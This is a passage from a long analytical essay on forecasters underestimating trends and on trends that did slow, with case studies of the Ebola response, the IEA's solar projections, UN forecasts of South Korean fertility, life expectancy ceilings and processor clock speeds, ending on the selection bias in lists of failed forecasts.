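On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating patients in Guinea, called the outbreak unprecedented because cases were appearing in so many separate places. A WHO spokesman publicly disagreed, noting that the number of cases was still small. For a time the figures seemed to support him. Guinea's total passed 200 around 20 April but was only about 235 by the second week of May. Neighbouring Liberia confirmed no new cases between early April and late May. Some of the foreign experts went home,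 believing the outbreak was nearly over.

Guinea's total then rose to about 330 by the start of June. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case in late May, and the disease returned to Liberia. In late June MSF said the epidemic was out of control, with patients in more than 60 places across the three countries. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 reported cases and more than 11,300 deaths.

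The spring figures were low partly because health workers were missing cases. Many families hid sick relatives or buried their dead in secret because they feared the treatment centres and the foreigners who ran them. In April an attack forced MSF to suspend work at its centre in Macenta. People also crossed the borders freely, while each country kept its own count. WHO later found that a woman who had stayed with the first affected family in Guinea had died in Sierra Leone in January, and that nobody had investigated her death.

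Past outbreaks gave people reason to expect this one to end. Health workers had contained every known outbreak since the discovery of Ebola in 1976, and the largest, in Uganda in 2000–2001, had about 425 cases. But authorities normally wait 42 days after the last possible exposure before declaring an outbreak over, twice the 21 days that symptoms can take to appear. Liberia came close to 42 days in May, but Guinea was still reporting new cases and people crossed the border between them every day, so Liberia's count was a poor guide on its own.

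Contact tracing offered another check. Health workers list everyone who has been near a patient and visit them for 21 days. A new patient who isn't on any list must have caught the virus from someone the workers missed, so even a few such patients are a sign that there are more cases than have been counted.

An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 found that the organisation lacked the capacity and culture to run a large emergency operation, and had delayed declaring an emergency without good reason. Experienced staff had given serious warnings in May and June, but these had not led to an adequate response, so the quiet spring explains only part of the delay.

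### Less activity or less observation

A count of cases, soldiers or protests depends on how much of the activity the observer can see:

reported activity = actual activity × share observed

If health workers report 40 cases one week and 20 a few weeks later, the epidemic may have halved. It may also be as large as before, if health workers are now finding half the share of cases they found earlier. The reported figures are the same either way, so the forecaster needs separate evidence of what share of cases health workers are finding.

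In Korea the enemy controlled how much of its force could be seen, and it had most reason to hide troops just before an attack. The figures from Manchuria were valuable because they did not depend on seeing troops in Korea. In Guinea fear had a similar effect, though nobody was trying to deceive WHO. As more people died in treatment centres, more families had reason to hide their sick, so the share of cases observed could fall while the epidemic grew.

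Better surveillance would have helped less in Iran. Contacts with the opposition might have shown that the movement was still organising during the lulls, but the analysts could already see that the Shah was holding back, and they misread his restraint. They needed to decide beforehand how much unrest without a crackdown would show that they were wrong about him. Devlin and Jervis recommended explicit predictions for this reason. Evidence against the Shah's strength arrived in small pieces over many months, and analysts who judge each piece separately can fail to notice that events they would have thought impossible a year earlier have become normal.

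Iran is the only one of the three cases with repeated dismissal. The CIA judged the regime safe in April and August, and its analysts remained optimistic during the September lull, underestimating the threat each time. But the case does not fully meet the four conditions for serial dismissal. Nobody had defined the trend in the protests or its rate, and the analysts were optimistic mainly because they already believed in the Shah's power. The record clearly links their optimism to a lull only in September.

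Far East Command mistook a lull for an ending once. It had also found China's inaction reassuring in early October, but China had not yet begun an offensive that could pause, and when the Chinese did attack, the command raised its estimate of the threat. In West Africa, the mistaken hope also arose during a single lull, in the spring. WHO was still slow to act in June and July, but there was no lull then because reported cases were rising.

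## Official projections of solar power and birth rates

The analysts who followed Korea and Iran did not publish the same figure at regular intervals, so it is hard to measure how they responded to new evidence. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and the United Nations (UN) publish new projections every year or two, covering many of the same future years. For a long time the IEA projected too little solar power, and the UN projected too many births in South Korea.

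### A test for slow learning

A forecast should already reflect any changes its author expects to make to it. If an agency forecasts 100 for 2030 but expects to raise this to 120 next year, it should publish 120 now. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and one upward revision should not make another more likely.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices used their information well. If they did, the correlation between successive revisions would be about zero, and would be positive as often as negative. It was positive in 50 of 51 tests, which means that each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before.

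A related test compares each revision with the error that remains after it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this regression:

outcome − forecast = α + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If β is zero, the size of a revision does not help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie above the new forecast after forecasters raise it and below it after they cut it. This means they revised in the right direction but not far enough, which economists call underreaction. If β is negative, they revised too far.

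Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation a year ahead. If α is zero and forecasters raise their average forecast from 2% to 2.5%, inflation will average about 3.1%, because the remaining error is 1.2 times the half-point revision.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) showed in an earlier version of the paper how this can happen even if every forecaster is rational. Suppose that each quarter a share λ of forecasters are too busy to look at new data and repeat their old forecast. Then

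average forecast = λ × previous average + (1 − λ) × up-to-date forecast

Rearranging this gives β = λ/(1 − λ). A β of 1.2 implies that λ is about 0.55, so the typical forecaster updates every 2.2 quarters, or six to seven months. The same formula applies if all forecasters update constantly but see only noisy data, and so sensibly give each new figure less than half the weight it would deserve if it were exact.

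Forecasters' delay in changing their figures shrank during recessions and nearly vanished after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They seem to respond faster to a large, visible shock than to small pieces of news, and a steady trend produces mostly small pieces of news.

Individual forecasters can also err in the opposite direction from their average. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on 22 series of American economic and financial forecasts. β was positive in 17 series when they used average forecasts, which indicates underreaction, but negative in 14 when they used individual forecasts, which indicates that the typical forecaster overreacted.

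Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they see different information. In an invented example, a quantity rises by 10 and each forecaster sees a separate, noisy estimate of the rise. Given the noise, each should change their forecast by only 30% of their estimate, but they change it by 45%. The estimates average 10, so the average forecast rises by 4.5, less than half of the true change. Yet each forecaster has put too much weight on their own estimate, and whoever saw the highest one has usually forecast too large a rise. Here β is about 1.2 for the average forecast and −0.3 for individual forecasts.

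Economists still dispute these results. Fuhrer examined three large surveys and found that individuals underreact too. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports work with Roman Frydman which found that forecasters do not keep making the same errors. If so, a single β for several decades combines periods in which forecasters behaved quite differently.

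The IEA is one forecaster, so averaging across forecasters cannot explain why its solar projections rise slowly. Either it gives new evidence too little weight, or it relies on an assumption that new evidence doesn't affect.

### The solar outlooks

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projects the world's energy system several decades ahead. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared its solar projections with what happened. He used 13 editions from a 16-year period, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017).

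His chart plots the capacity of the solar panels installed each year in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts produced in full sunshine. A thick black line shows actual installations and curves steeply upwards. Each edition of the Outlook adds a thin line for its projection, which starts near the latest actual figure and then stays roughly level or falls. The next edition's line starts from a higher point and runs level again.

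A level line on this chart still means more solar power. If the world installs 100 GW every year, total capacity grows in a straight line. The trend the IEA missed was the growth in yearly installations.

The chart became popular because each new edition of the Outlook repeated the mistake. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the 2018 Outlook's main scenario projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035. In 2025 the world installed about 690 GW.

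A study from LUT University in Finland, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, went further back and covered every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. According to a summary in pv magazine by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT, the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for wind and especially solar were far too low. The IEA therefore did not have a general tendency to underestimate growth.

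The IEA's net-zero scenario describes how the world could cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. In the 2022 version, yearly solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world passed that figure in 2025, although the two counts may not use quite the same method. Weak policy assumptions cannot explain the scenario's low solar figure, because its climate target is so demanding. The figure could be low because the scenario relies on other technologies, and Lopez and colleagues argue that it makes too little use of electricity to produce fuels.

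They are not neutral, since their own research describes a world that runs largely on solar power. They expect yearly installations to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW in the 2030s, but nobody can check most of these forecasts yet.

### Scenarios and market forecasts

The IEA replies that the scenarios in its Outlook are not meant as forecasts. *World Energy Outlook 2024* says that its Stated Policies Scenario gives "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel today", based on current policies, market data and technology costs.

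This defence is partly right, because solar power depended heavily on subsidies for many years and nobody could know which governments would extend them. But readers want to know what will happen, and often treat the central scenario as a prediction. When the 2025 Outlook came out, RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* noted that many people were asking which scenario was most likely.

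The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined the IEA's main scenarios in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. In the 2017 Outlook, renewing expiring policies instead of letting them lapse almost doubled yearly installations by 2040. More ambitious policies roughly doubled installations again. Koomey concluded that policy was the main driver of solar power in the IEA's model, and perhaps the only one.

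He saw two problems with this. First, if existing policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, keeping them should have produced more growth, not level yearly additions. Second, solar panels become cheaper as factories make more of them. Their cost fell by 20% to 25% each time the total number ever produced doubled. If the world had 500 GW and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total would grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and costs would fall by another 40% to 49%. It would be odd if yearly sales didn't rise at all while costs fell that much.

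Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained a fixed limit on the share of wind and solar power, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. He had found such limits in an American government model years earlier, but he admitted that such a limit should not take effect in the first year of a scenario.

The IEA's other main series, an annual report on renewable energy now called *Renewables*, is a better test because the agency treats it as a forecast. Each report covers about five years, and the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) calls this its "medium-term forecast". If the scenario defence fully explained the IEA's errors, these short forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

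In *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, Evans (2016) compared the International Energy Agency's reports from 2013 to 2016. In each report, the IEA projected that yearly additions of renewable power would fall at first and then stay level, although they had grown every year for a decade. The forecasts cover all renewable power, including wind and hydropower, but wind and solar accounted for about three quarters of the expected growth.

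The 2016 report forecast that the world would add 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018, after a record 153 GW in 2015. Its forecast for 2016 was too low even though it came out in October, when most of the year was over. The IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) put that year's actual additions at almost 165 GW. The report's total for 2016 to 2021 implied an average of about 137 GW a year from 2019 to 2021, but the world added 280 GW in 2020, according to *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021).

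The IEA knew about its record. From 2015 it published an "accelerated case" alongside its main forecast, and in the 2016 report this case was 29% higher. Paolo Frankl, the head of its renewable energy division, told reporters that flat growth was not the only possibility and that investment "really depends on policies", even where solar was already cheaper than fossil fuels. Critics such as Christian Breyer of LUT University answered that the IEA overestimated costs by 20% to 30%.

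Nordhaus's test requires several forecasts for the same target. The IEA's forecasts for 2016 did not always move in one direction. It expected 132 GW in its 2013 report, cut this to 124 GW in 2015 and raised it to 148 GW a year later. The forecasts that Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, collected for a later period rose each time:

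| IEA report | Forecast for renewable additions in 2022–2026 | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +404 GW (37%) |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +424 GW (28%) |

The IEA attributed the 2022 increase in its forecast to high fossil fuel prices and the policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It could not have foreseen these, and forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn of important new policies. But nearly half of the total increase came in the 2021 report, before the invasion.

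Even the highest of these forecasts was too low. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* gives a later IEA forecast of about 4,770 GW for 2026 to 2031, 57% more than the world added from 2020 to 2025. That puts the 2020 to 2025 total at about 3,040 GW. Subtracting 280 GW for 2020 and roughly 300 GW for 2021 leaves about 2,460 GW for 2022 to 2025. The world therefore passed the 2022 report's five-year figure in four years, and added more than twice what the IEA expected in 2020.

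Both upward revisions still fell short of the outcome, as we would expect if β were positive. But two revisions for the same five years are far too few to estimate β. The case against the IEA depends more on how often it forecast a flat market that then grew, in reports from 2013 onwards and in Outlooks for a decade before that.

### Has solar growth slowed?

The world installed about 690 GW of solar capacity in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme, a research network that keeps its own count. Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026) reports that growth was more moderate than in the two exceptional years before. China installed 415 GW and accounted for almost two thirds of the increase.

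Yearly installations were around 100 GW in 2018 and had grown by about 32% a year on average since then. At 32% a year they double in two and a half years, and at 15% they would take five. If we define the trend as growth by a constant percentage, 2025 was a setback. But installations still rose by 90 GW that year, nearly as much as the world installed in 2018, so anyone who expected a flat market in 2025 was wrong.

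The IEA had again been cautious. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 GW of new solar for that year and slightly less annually from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The gap between 600 and 690 GW probably exaggerates the IEA's error, because the IEA and the research network must count differently. The network had already counted about 600 GW for 2024, yet the IEA called its own lower figure for 2025 a record.

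In the same report, the IEA cut its forecast of growth in all renewables from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA* (2025). It attributed the cut mainly to policy changes. The IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) shows that the forecast for the United States fell by almost half after the government brought forward the end of tax credits and restricted building on federal land. The IEA was reacting to bad news, but it could point to a cause, and the overall cut was small.

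The evidence for 2026 is incomplete. According to a headline from Industrial Info Resources, additions of all renewables dipped in 2026 and are expected to surge from 2027, but this does not show how much of the dip came from solar. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), a news agency report from November, reports that China's share of new renewable capacity will fall from over 60% in 2025 to an average of 53% as the country changes its policies.

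The IEA is again forecasting a flat solar market. It expects about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 GW a year, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That is almost exactly the total it forecast a year earlier for 2025 to 2030.

This time the forecast may be right. Installations must level off eventually, because the world needs only so much electricity at noon, and the market is now so large that Chinese policy can reduce the global total. Evans wrote in 2016 that the IEA's flat forecast might one day prove correct. If it does, the IEA will deserve some credit for the forecast but not for its timing, since it would have made the same forecast in any year.

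### South Korea's birth rate

Official forecasters have made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. The total fertility rate is the average number of children women would have over their lives at today's birth rates for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. South Korea's rate fell below this level in the 1980s, dropped to about 1.1 in 2005 and reached 0.72 in 2023, the lowest of any sizeable country.

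The UN publishes projections for every country about every two years. Here are three of them for South Korea, next to the average of the rates that the country later recorded:

| UN edition | Period | Projected fertility | Recorded fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010–2015 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2017 | 2015–2020 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 2020–2025 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The errors are proportionally large, since 1.1 is nearly 40% above 0.8, and each projection covered a period that had already begun or was about to begin. The UN lowered its starting point each time, but its projections were still too high.

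South Korea's own statistics office made a similar series of projections. In 2016 it expected fertility to recover to 1.38 in the long run. It cut this to 1.27 in 2019, 1.21 in 2021 and 1.08 in 2023. Each projection included a rebound, starting from a lower point than the one before. All three revisions were downward, which should make us suspicious under Nordhaus's test.

The rebound comes from an assumption about the long run. In the 2000s the UN assumed that fertility in all low-fertility countries would move towards 1.85. In 2010 it replaced this rule with a statistical model. Once a country's fertility has fallen and begun to recover, the model treats it like this:

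next rate = μ + ρ × (current rate − μ) + noise

μ is a long-run level, and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the rate returns to it. Each step covers five years. In the first version μ was 2.1 for every country, and later versions estimate it separately for each country.

Suppose that μ is 1.5, ρ is 0.9 and the current rate is 0.8. The model then projects a rate of 0.87 after five years and 1.09 after 25. If the rate falls further, to 0.7, the model projects a recovery from there. The central projection rises whenever fertility is below μ, so a further fall only lowers the point from which the projected rebound starts. Plotted together, successive projections look like Hoekstra's chart turned upside down, with a falling line for actual fertility and a rising line branching off it for each edition's projection.

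The UN had evidence for a rebound, since fertility recovered in a number of European countries after the 1990s. But it modelled recovery using data from countries where fertility had already risen for two periods in a row. Although those data can show how fast a recovery proceeds once it starts, they are much less useful for predicting whether a country like South Korea will have one.

Demographers also had a theoretical reason to expect some recovery. When women postpone having children, births shift to later years, so the current rate drops even if women end up with as many children as before. If the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years every year, the rate falls by about 10%. A recorded rate of 0.8 would then rise to about 0.89 once postponement stopped, far too little to bring fertility back to 1.5.

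South Korea's fertility rate then did begin to rise, from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and about 0.80 in 2025. More couples had married, some after delaying their weddings during the pandemic. Births also rose because the relatively large generation born in the early 1990s reached its thirties, but this doesn't by itself raise the fertility rate, which adjusts for the number of women.

In its 2023 projection, the statistics office expected fertility to bottom out at 0.65 in 2025, which proved too low. The office had underestimated the decline for years, but this time it seems to have assumed that the latest fall would continue just before it stopped. The upturn gives some support to the idea of a rebound, but two years of growth have only brought fertility back to roughly its 2021 level, far below the rates in earlier projections.

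### Forecasts that follow the latest value

Interest-rate forecasts go wrong in a different way. Spiwoks, Gubaydullina and Hein (2011), in *Trapped in the Here and Now*, examined 158,022 forecasts of interest rates and bond yields in twelve countries, most of them from banks and research institutes. In 98.5% of 1,182 series, the forecasts were a better match for the actual rate on the day they were made than for the rate on the day they were meant to predict. They cite earlier studies that looked for the same pattern in exchange-rate forecasts.

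The forecasters in effect presented current German bond yields as their forecasts, which they raised when yields rose and lowered when yields fell. They expected a low of 5.8% around the turn of 1995, when yields reached a high of 7.6%. A year later they expected a high of 7.6%, but yields fell to a low of 5.9%.

Forecasting that an exchange rate will stay close to its current value can be reasonable. It is the best forecast if all available news is already in today's price and future changes are random. Someone who always forecast the current value would fail the test that Spiwoks and colleagues used, although nobody could do better under those conditions.

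The IEA's flat projections for solar power repeat the previous year's installations, much like a forecast that bond yields or exchange rates will stay at their latest value. Yields and exchange rates go up and down, so that forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But solar installations rose almost every year, so the IEA's projections were too low for two decades.

US interest rates also followed a long trend, and forecasters erred in one direction. Rates fell for most of the period Bordalo and colleagues studied, and average forecasts of the ten-year government bond yield, made about a year ahead, were 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points too high. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to forecasters adjusting only partly to the decline.

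### Why institutions adjust slowly

Unlike a private forecaster, a government-backed agency has some good reasons to publish cautious figures. The IEA cannot easily assume that a member country will pass a law it hasn't proposed, and governments can at least use a projection based on existing policy to see what they have achieved so far. But if governments keep strengthening their policies, this convention makes every projection too low. The agency could keep the convention for its scenarios and publish a separate estimate of how policies usually change.

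Policy assumptions cannot explain the error in South Korea's population projections, because the birth rate kept falling while Korean governments spent heavily to raise it. In both cases, the institution applies the same rule in every edition. The IEA assumes a flat solar market, and the UN assumes that birth rates will return to a long-run level. A common rule helps the UN treat nearly 200 countries alike, since no government can complain that it was singled out for decline. But a country that departs from the usual pattern gets a poor projection until the UN changes the rule for every country.

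Institutions may also want each edition to resemble the last. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that major forecasters absorbed new information slowly, which is consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. Suppose an agency publishes 100, comes to believe the true figure is 200, and closes a third of the remaining gap each year. It will publish 133, then 156, then 170. Every revision is upward and outsiders can predict the next one, even though the agency learnt nothing new after the first year.

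This explanation fits the Korean statistics office, which cut its long-run figure in several modest steps. It fits the IEA less well. An agency that wanted to hide a change of mind would be unlikely to raise a five-year forecast by 37% and then by 28%, and to advertise the second increase as its largest ever upward revision. It would also have no reason to cut its forecast for 2016 before raising it. The IEA revised the level of its forecasts but kept their flat shape.

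Finally, standing out can damage a forecaster's reputation, because a mistake is harder to excuse when nobody else made it. Nordhaus and Durlauf thought that forecasters might be moving towards a consensus, and Spiwoks and colleagues list herding among five possible explanations for their results. The others include anchoring on the current value and choosing a safe estimate to avoid a big mistake. Evans notes that many other organisations missed the growth of renewable energy along with the IEA. They may have copied each other or just used similar models.

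Some evidence counts against explanations based on reputation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar underreaction in the inflation expectations of ordinary consumers, who have no reputation as forecasters to protect. Competition can even have the opposite effect. Bordalo and colleagues cite a model in which forecasters competing for a single prize give their private information too much weight, because they can't win by agreeing with everyone else. Reputation may still affect institutions such as the IEA, but nobody has shown how much.

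### Setbacks or a standing assumption

Neither case meets all four conditions for serial dismissal. Both involve an easily defined quantity and dated forecasts from the same institution, with errors mostly in the same direction, but neither meets the condition that the dismissals follow setbacks. The IEA's 2016 forecast of a shrinking market followed a record year, and its Outlooks projected a flat market after both good and bad years. In South Korea, where the trend was downward, a setback would be a rise in fertility. Fertility did rise at times, for instance from 1.15 in 2009 to 1.30 in 2012, and this may have made a recovery look more plausible. But the UN also projected a recovery when fertility was falling.

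A standing assumption caused most of the error in both cases. This resembles the trend damping that psychologists have found in the laboratory more than an overreaction to bad news, although here the damping came from a model or a convention. A forecaster who overreacts to setbacks needs to wait for more data, but more data did not help the IEA or the UN, because they updated the starting point each year and kept the assumption. They needed to compare their old projections with the outcomes to find which assumption had caused the errors.

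## Trends that did slow, and the bias in choosing cases

Forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off were wrong for two decades, but other well-known trends have slowed. Life expectancy is rising more slowly in the countries where it is highest, processor clock speeds have barely increased since the mid-2000s, and no aircraft has beaten the official speed record since 1976.

### Life expectancy

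*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000, at almost 85. The record rose by 0.243 years, or nearly three months, per year, and a straight line fits it almost perfectly (r² = 0.992). The record is a better guide than one country's figures, because a country that catches up fast and then keeps pace with the leader appears to be levelling off.

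Experts had repeatedly proposed ceilings on life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest possible death rate for each age group and calculated that life expectancy could never exceed 64.75 years. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues wrote that 50-year-olds should not expect more than 35 further years unless scientists learnt to slow ageing, and Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. On average, the ceilings published between 1928 and 1990 lasted five years. Most came from different people, who based them on ideas about biology and the lowest achievable death rates, so they reflect a standing assumption that a limit existed more than a reaction to setbacks.

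Oeppen and Vaupel recommended extrapolating the linear trend in record life expectancy, which would reach 100 years by about 2060. A critic in the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* objected that they looked only at the mathematics and ignored the biology.

Later work suggests that the line was never quite straight. In *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues left out the data before 1870, partly because Norway had not registered all deaths. They also mention doubts about the New Zealand figures, which cover a small population of unusually healthy immigrants. Record life expectancy rose by 0.31 years annually from 1870 to 1960, by 0.23 from 1960 to 2009 and by 0.15 from 2009 to 2019. On the old line, life expectancy for Japanese women would have been about 90 by 2019, but the record was about 87. Ten years is a short period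 for estimating a slope, and Spijker and colleagues call their results tentative.

Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, found that gains in life expectancy across 166 countries slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010. This is weaker evidence against Oeppen and Vaupel, because many of those countries were catching up with the leaders.

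All these figures are for period life expectancy, the average age at death if one year's death rates applied for a whole lifetime. Cohort life expectancy is the average age that people born in a given year actually reach. A single bad year doesn't distort it, but nobody can observe it until nearly everyone in the cohort has died. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, therefore forecast the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

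From the 1900 birth cohort to the 1938 cohort, the highest cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods. In all six, the gains fell by 37% to 52%, and no cohort reached an average of 100.

They also tested whether their methods were too pessimistic by making forecasts for people born from 1919 to 1938, whose actual life expectancy they already knew. The table compares the average error in that test with the gap between the old trend and the new forecasts. All figures are in years and refer to the leading country.

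| Method | Forecast gain per birth year | Gap below the old trend, 1939–1958 cohorts | Error in the test, 1919–1938 cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-splines | 0.29 | 2.75 | 0.36 |
| C-STAD | 0.28 | 2.98 | 0.92 |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 3.01 | 2.37 |
| CoDa | 0.24 | 2.85 | 2.06 |
| United Nations, 2024 | 0.23 | 4.31 | not tested |
| Linear Lee–Carter | 0.22 | 3.62 | 1.53 |

The Lee–Carter method underestimated lifespans by 2.37 years in the test, so a similar error today could account for 79% of its gap. For CP-splines, the figure is only 13%. The six methods also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Lee–Carter, for example, projects death rates that fall by a constant percentage. As the rates approach zero, the same percentage drop saves fewer lives, so the method tends to forecast slower gains than a straight line through life expectancy.

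The better evidence comes from deaths that have already happened. In Switzerland, the average gain falls from 0.52 to 0.20 years per cohort. Lower gains among children under five explain 54% of the drop, and including everyone up to age 20 raises the share to 70%. Every cohort in the study had already passed these ages, so this part of the slowdown does not depend on a forecast. If death rates fell twice as fast as Andrade and colleagues expect, Swiss gains would still reach only 0.32 years per cohort.

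A forecaster could have identified this cause decades ago. In 1950, 26 of every 1,000 Swiss babies died in their first year. If medicine had saved all of them and each had lived to 80, average life expectancy would have risen by about two years, which is less than five cohorts' worth of gains at the old rate. Oeppen and Vaupel knew that most of the gains before 1950 had come from younger people. They expected falling death rates among the old to take over, and for several decades they did.

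Nobody could calculate how fast death rates among the old would fall. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, from the French demographic institute INED, argues that the pace depends on innovations whose form and timing are unknown. The dispute now is whether such innovations can replace the gains in life expectancy that once came from falling child mortality.

*Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) describes a study which found that average lifespans in long-lived countries rose between 1990 and 2019, but the maximum did not. However, *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* finds that in 19 countries, people born between 1910 and 1950 are reaching very high death rates at later ages than earlier generations did, which counts against a fixed limit.

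Olshansky told TIME (2024) that his group had predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow in the early 21st century. He was wrong about the ceiling on life expectancy at age 50, but he has a good case that the gains have slowed. Andrade and colleagues do not claim to have found a biological limit, and Spijker and colleagues see no evidence that record life expectancy has reached one.

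### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it carries out per second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips grew about 45% a year between 1993 and 2004, from 66 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Over the next twenty years it grew less than 3% a year, reaching about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. During those twenty years, the number of transistors on a large chip rose from roughly a hundred million to tens of billions.

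Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could also be faster. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by 1.4, so even if the clock runs 1.4 times faster, the transistor uses half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so each square millimetre of the chip gets no hotter. This is Dennard scaling.

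Dennard scaling ended because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. At room temperature, lowering the voltage at which a transistor switches by roughly 60 to 100 millivolts increases the current it leaks when off tenfold. With the voltage fixed, the smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead.

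Engineers had identified the cause well before then. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage would not scale like the transistor's other properties. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if the trend continued. The exact year was harder to predict, but someone who checked the voltage and heat of each new generation, rather than only the smooth curve of past clock speeds, could see the limit approaching.

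### Airspeed records

The SR-71, an American spy plane, has held the official speed record since July 1976, when it flew at about 3,530 km/h. Astral Codex Ten suggests an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a faster type of engine.

Faster aircraft were still physically possible, but the demand for them disappeared. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, had flown at about 7,270 km/h, though it doesn't count for the official record because a bomber carried it into the air. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and supersonic airliners burned a lot of fuel and produced sonic booms. The US Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, five years before the SR-71's record. This decision was an early sign of weak demand, though it did not prove that no military would want a faster plane.

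Simple arithmetic also showed that the trend could not last much longer. The record was about 976 km/h in 1945 and grew by just over 4% a year until 1976. At that rate, it would reach about 28,000 km/h in 2026, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. A forecaster in 1976 could have been confident that growth would slow within 50 years, but could not have known from this calculation that it would stop immediately.

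### What lists of failed forecasts leave out

Few people remember who correctly predicted that clock speeds would stall, because correctly predicting the end of a trend makes a dull story. Failed dismissals are funnier and easier to find, since the trends are still in the news. The mock hall of fame on Astral Codex Ten, which excludes correct forecasts by design, contains three failed dismissals: the UN's projections of birth rates, official projections of solar power, and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons.

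Ten remembered failures therefore reveal nothing about how accurate dismissals usually are:

| Failed dismissals | Correct dismissals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% |

The list of failures is the same in each row. To find what share of dismissals were correct, a researcher would have to collect all dismissals of a certain kind, for example from every forecast in one magazine over 20 years, before looking at the outcomes.

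People also tend to define a trend only after it has continued. Suppose 100 quantities each double every year for five years, and a sceptic predicts that all of them will now stop growing. If 60 stop and 40 continue for another five years, the sceptic was right 60% of the time. But a writer who later looks for ten-year trends will find only the 40 that continued, so the sceptic will seem to have been wrong every time. Moore's law similarly looks more durable because most people now use the name for the slower doubling that replaced the original one.

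The five-year average for broken ceilings on life expectancy needs similar care, because it leaves out any ceiling that holds, however long it lasts. Oeppen and Vaupel calculated the average from ceilings published up to 1990 and acknowledged that life expectancy had not yet passed some of the newer ones. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, repeats the average without this qualification.

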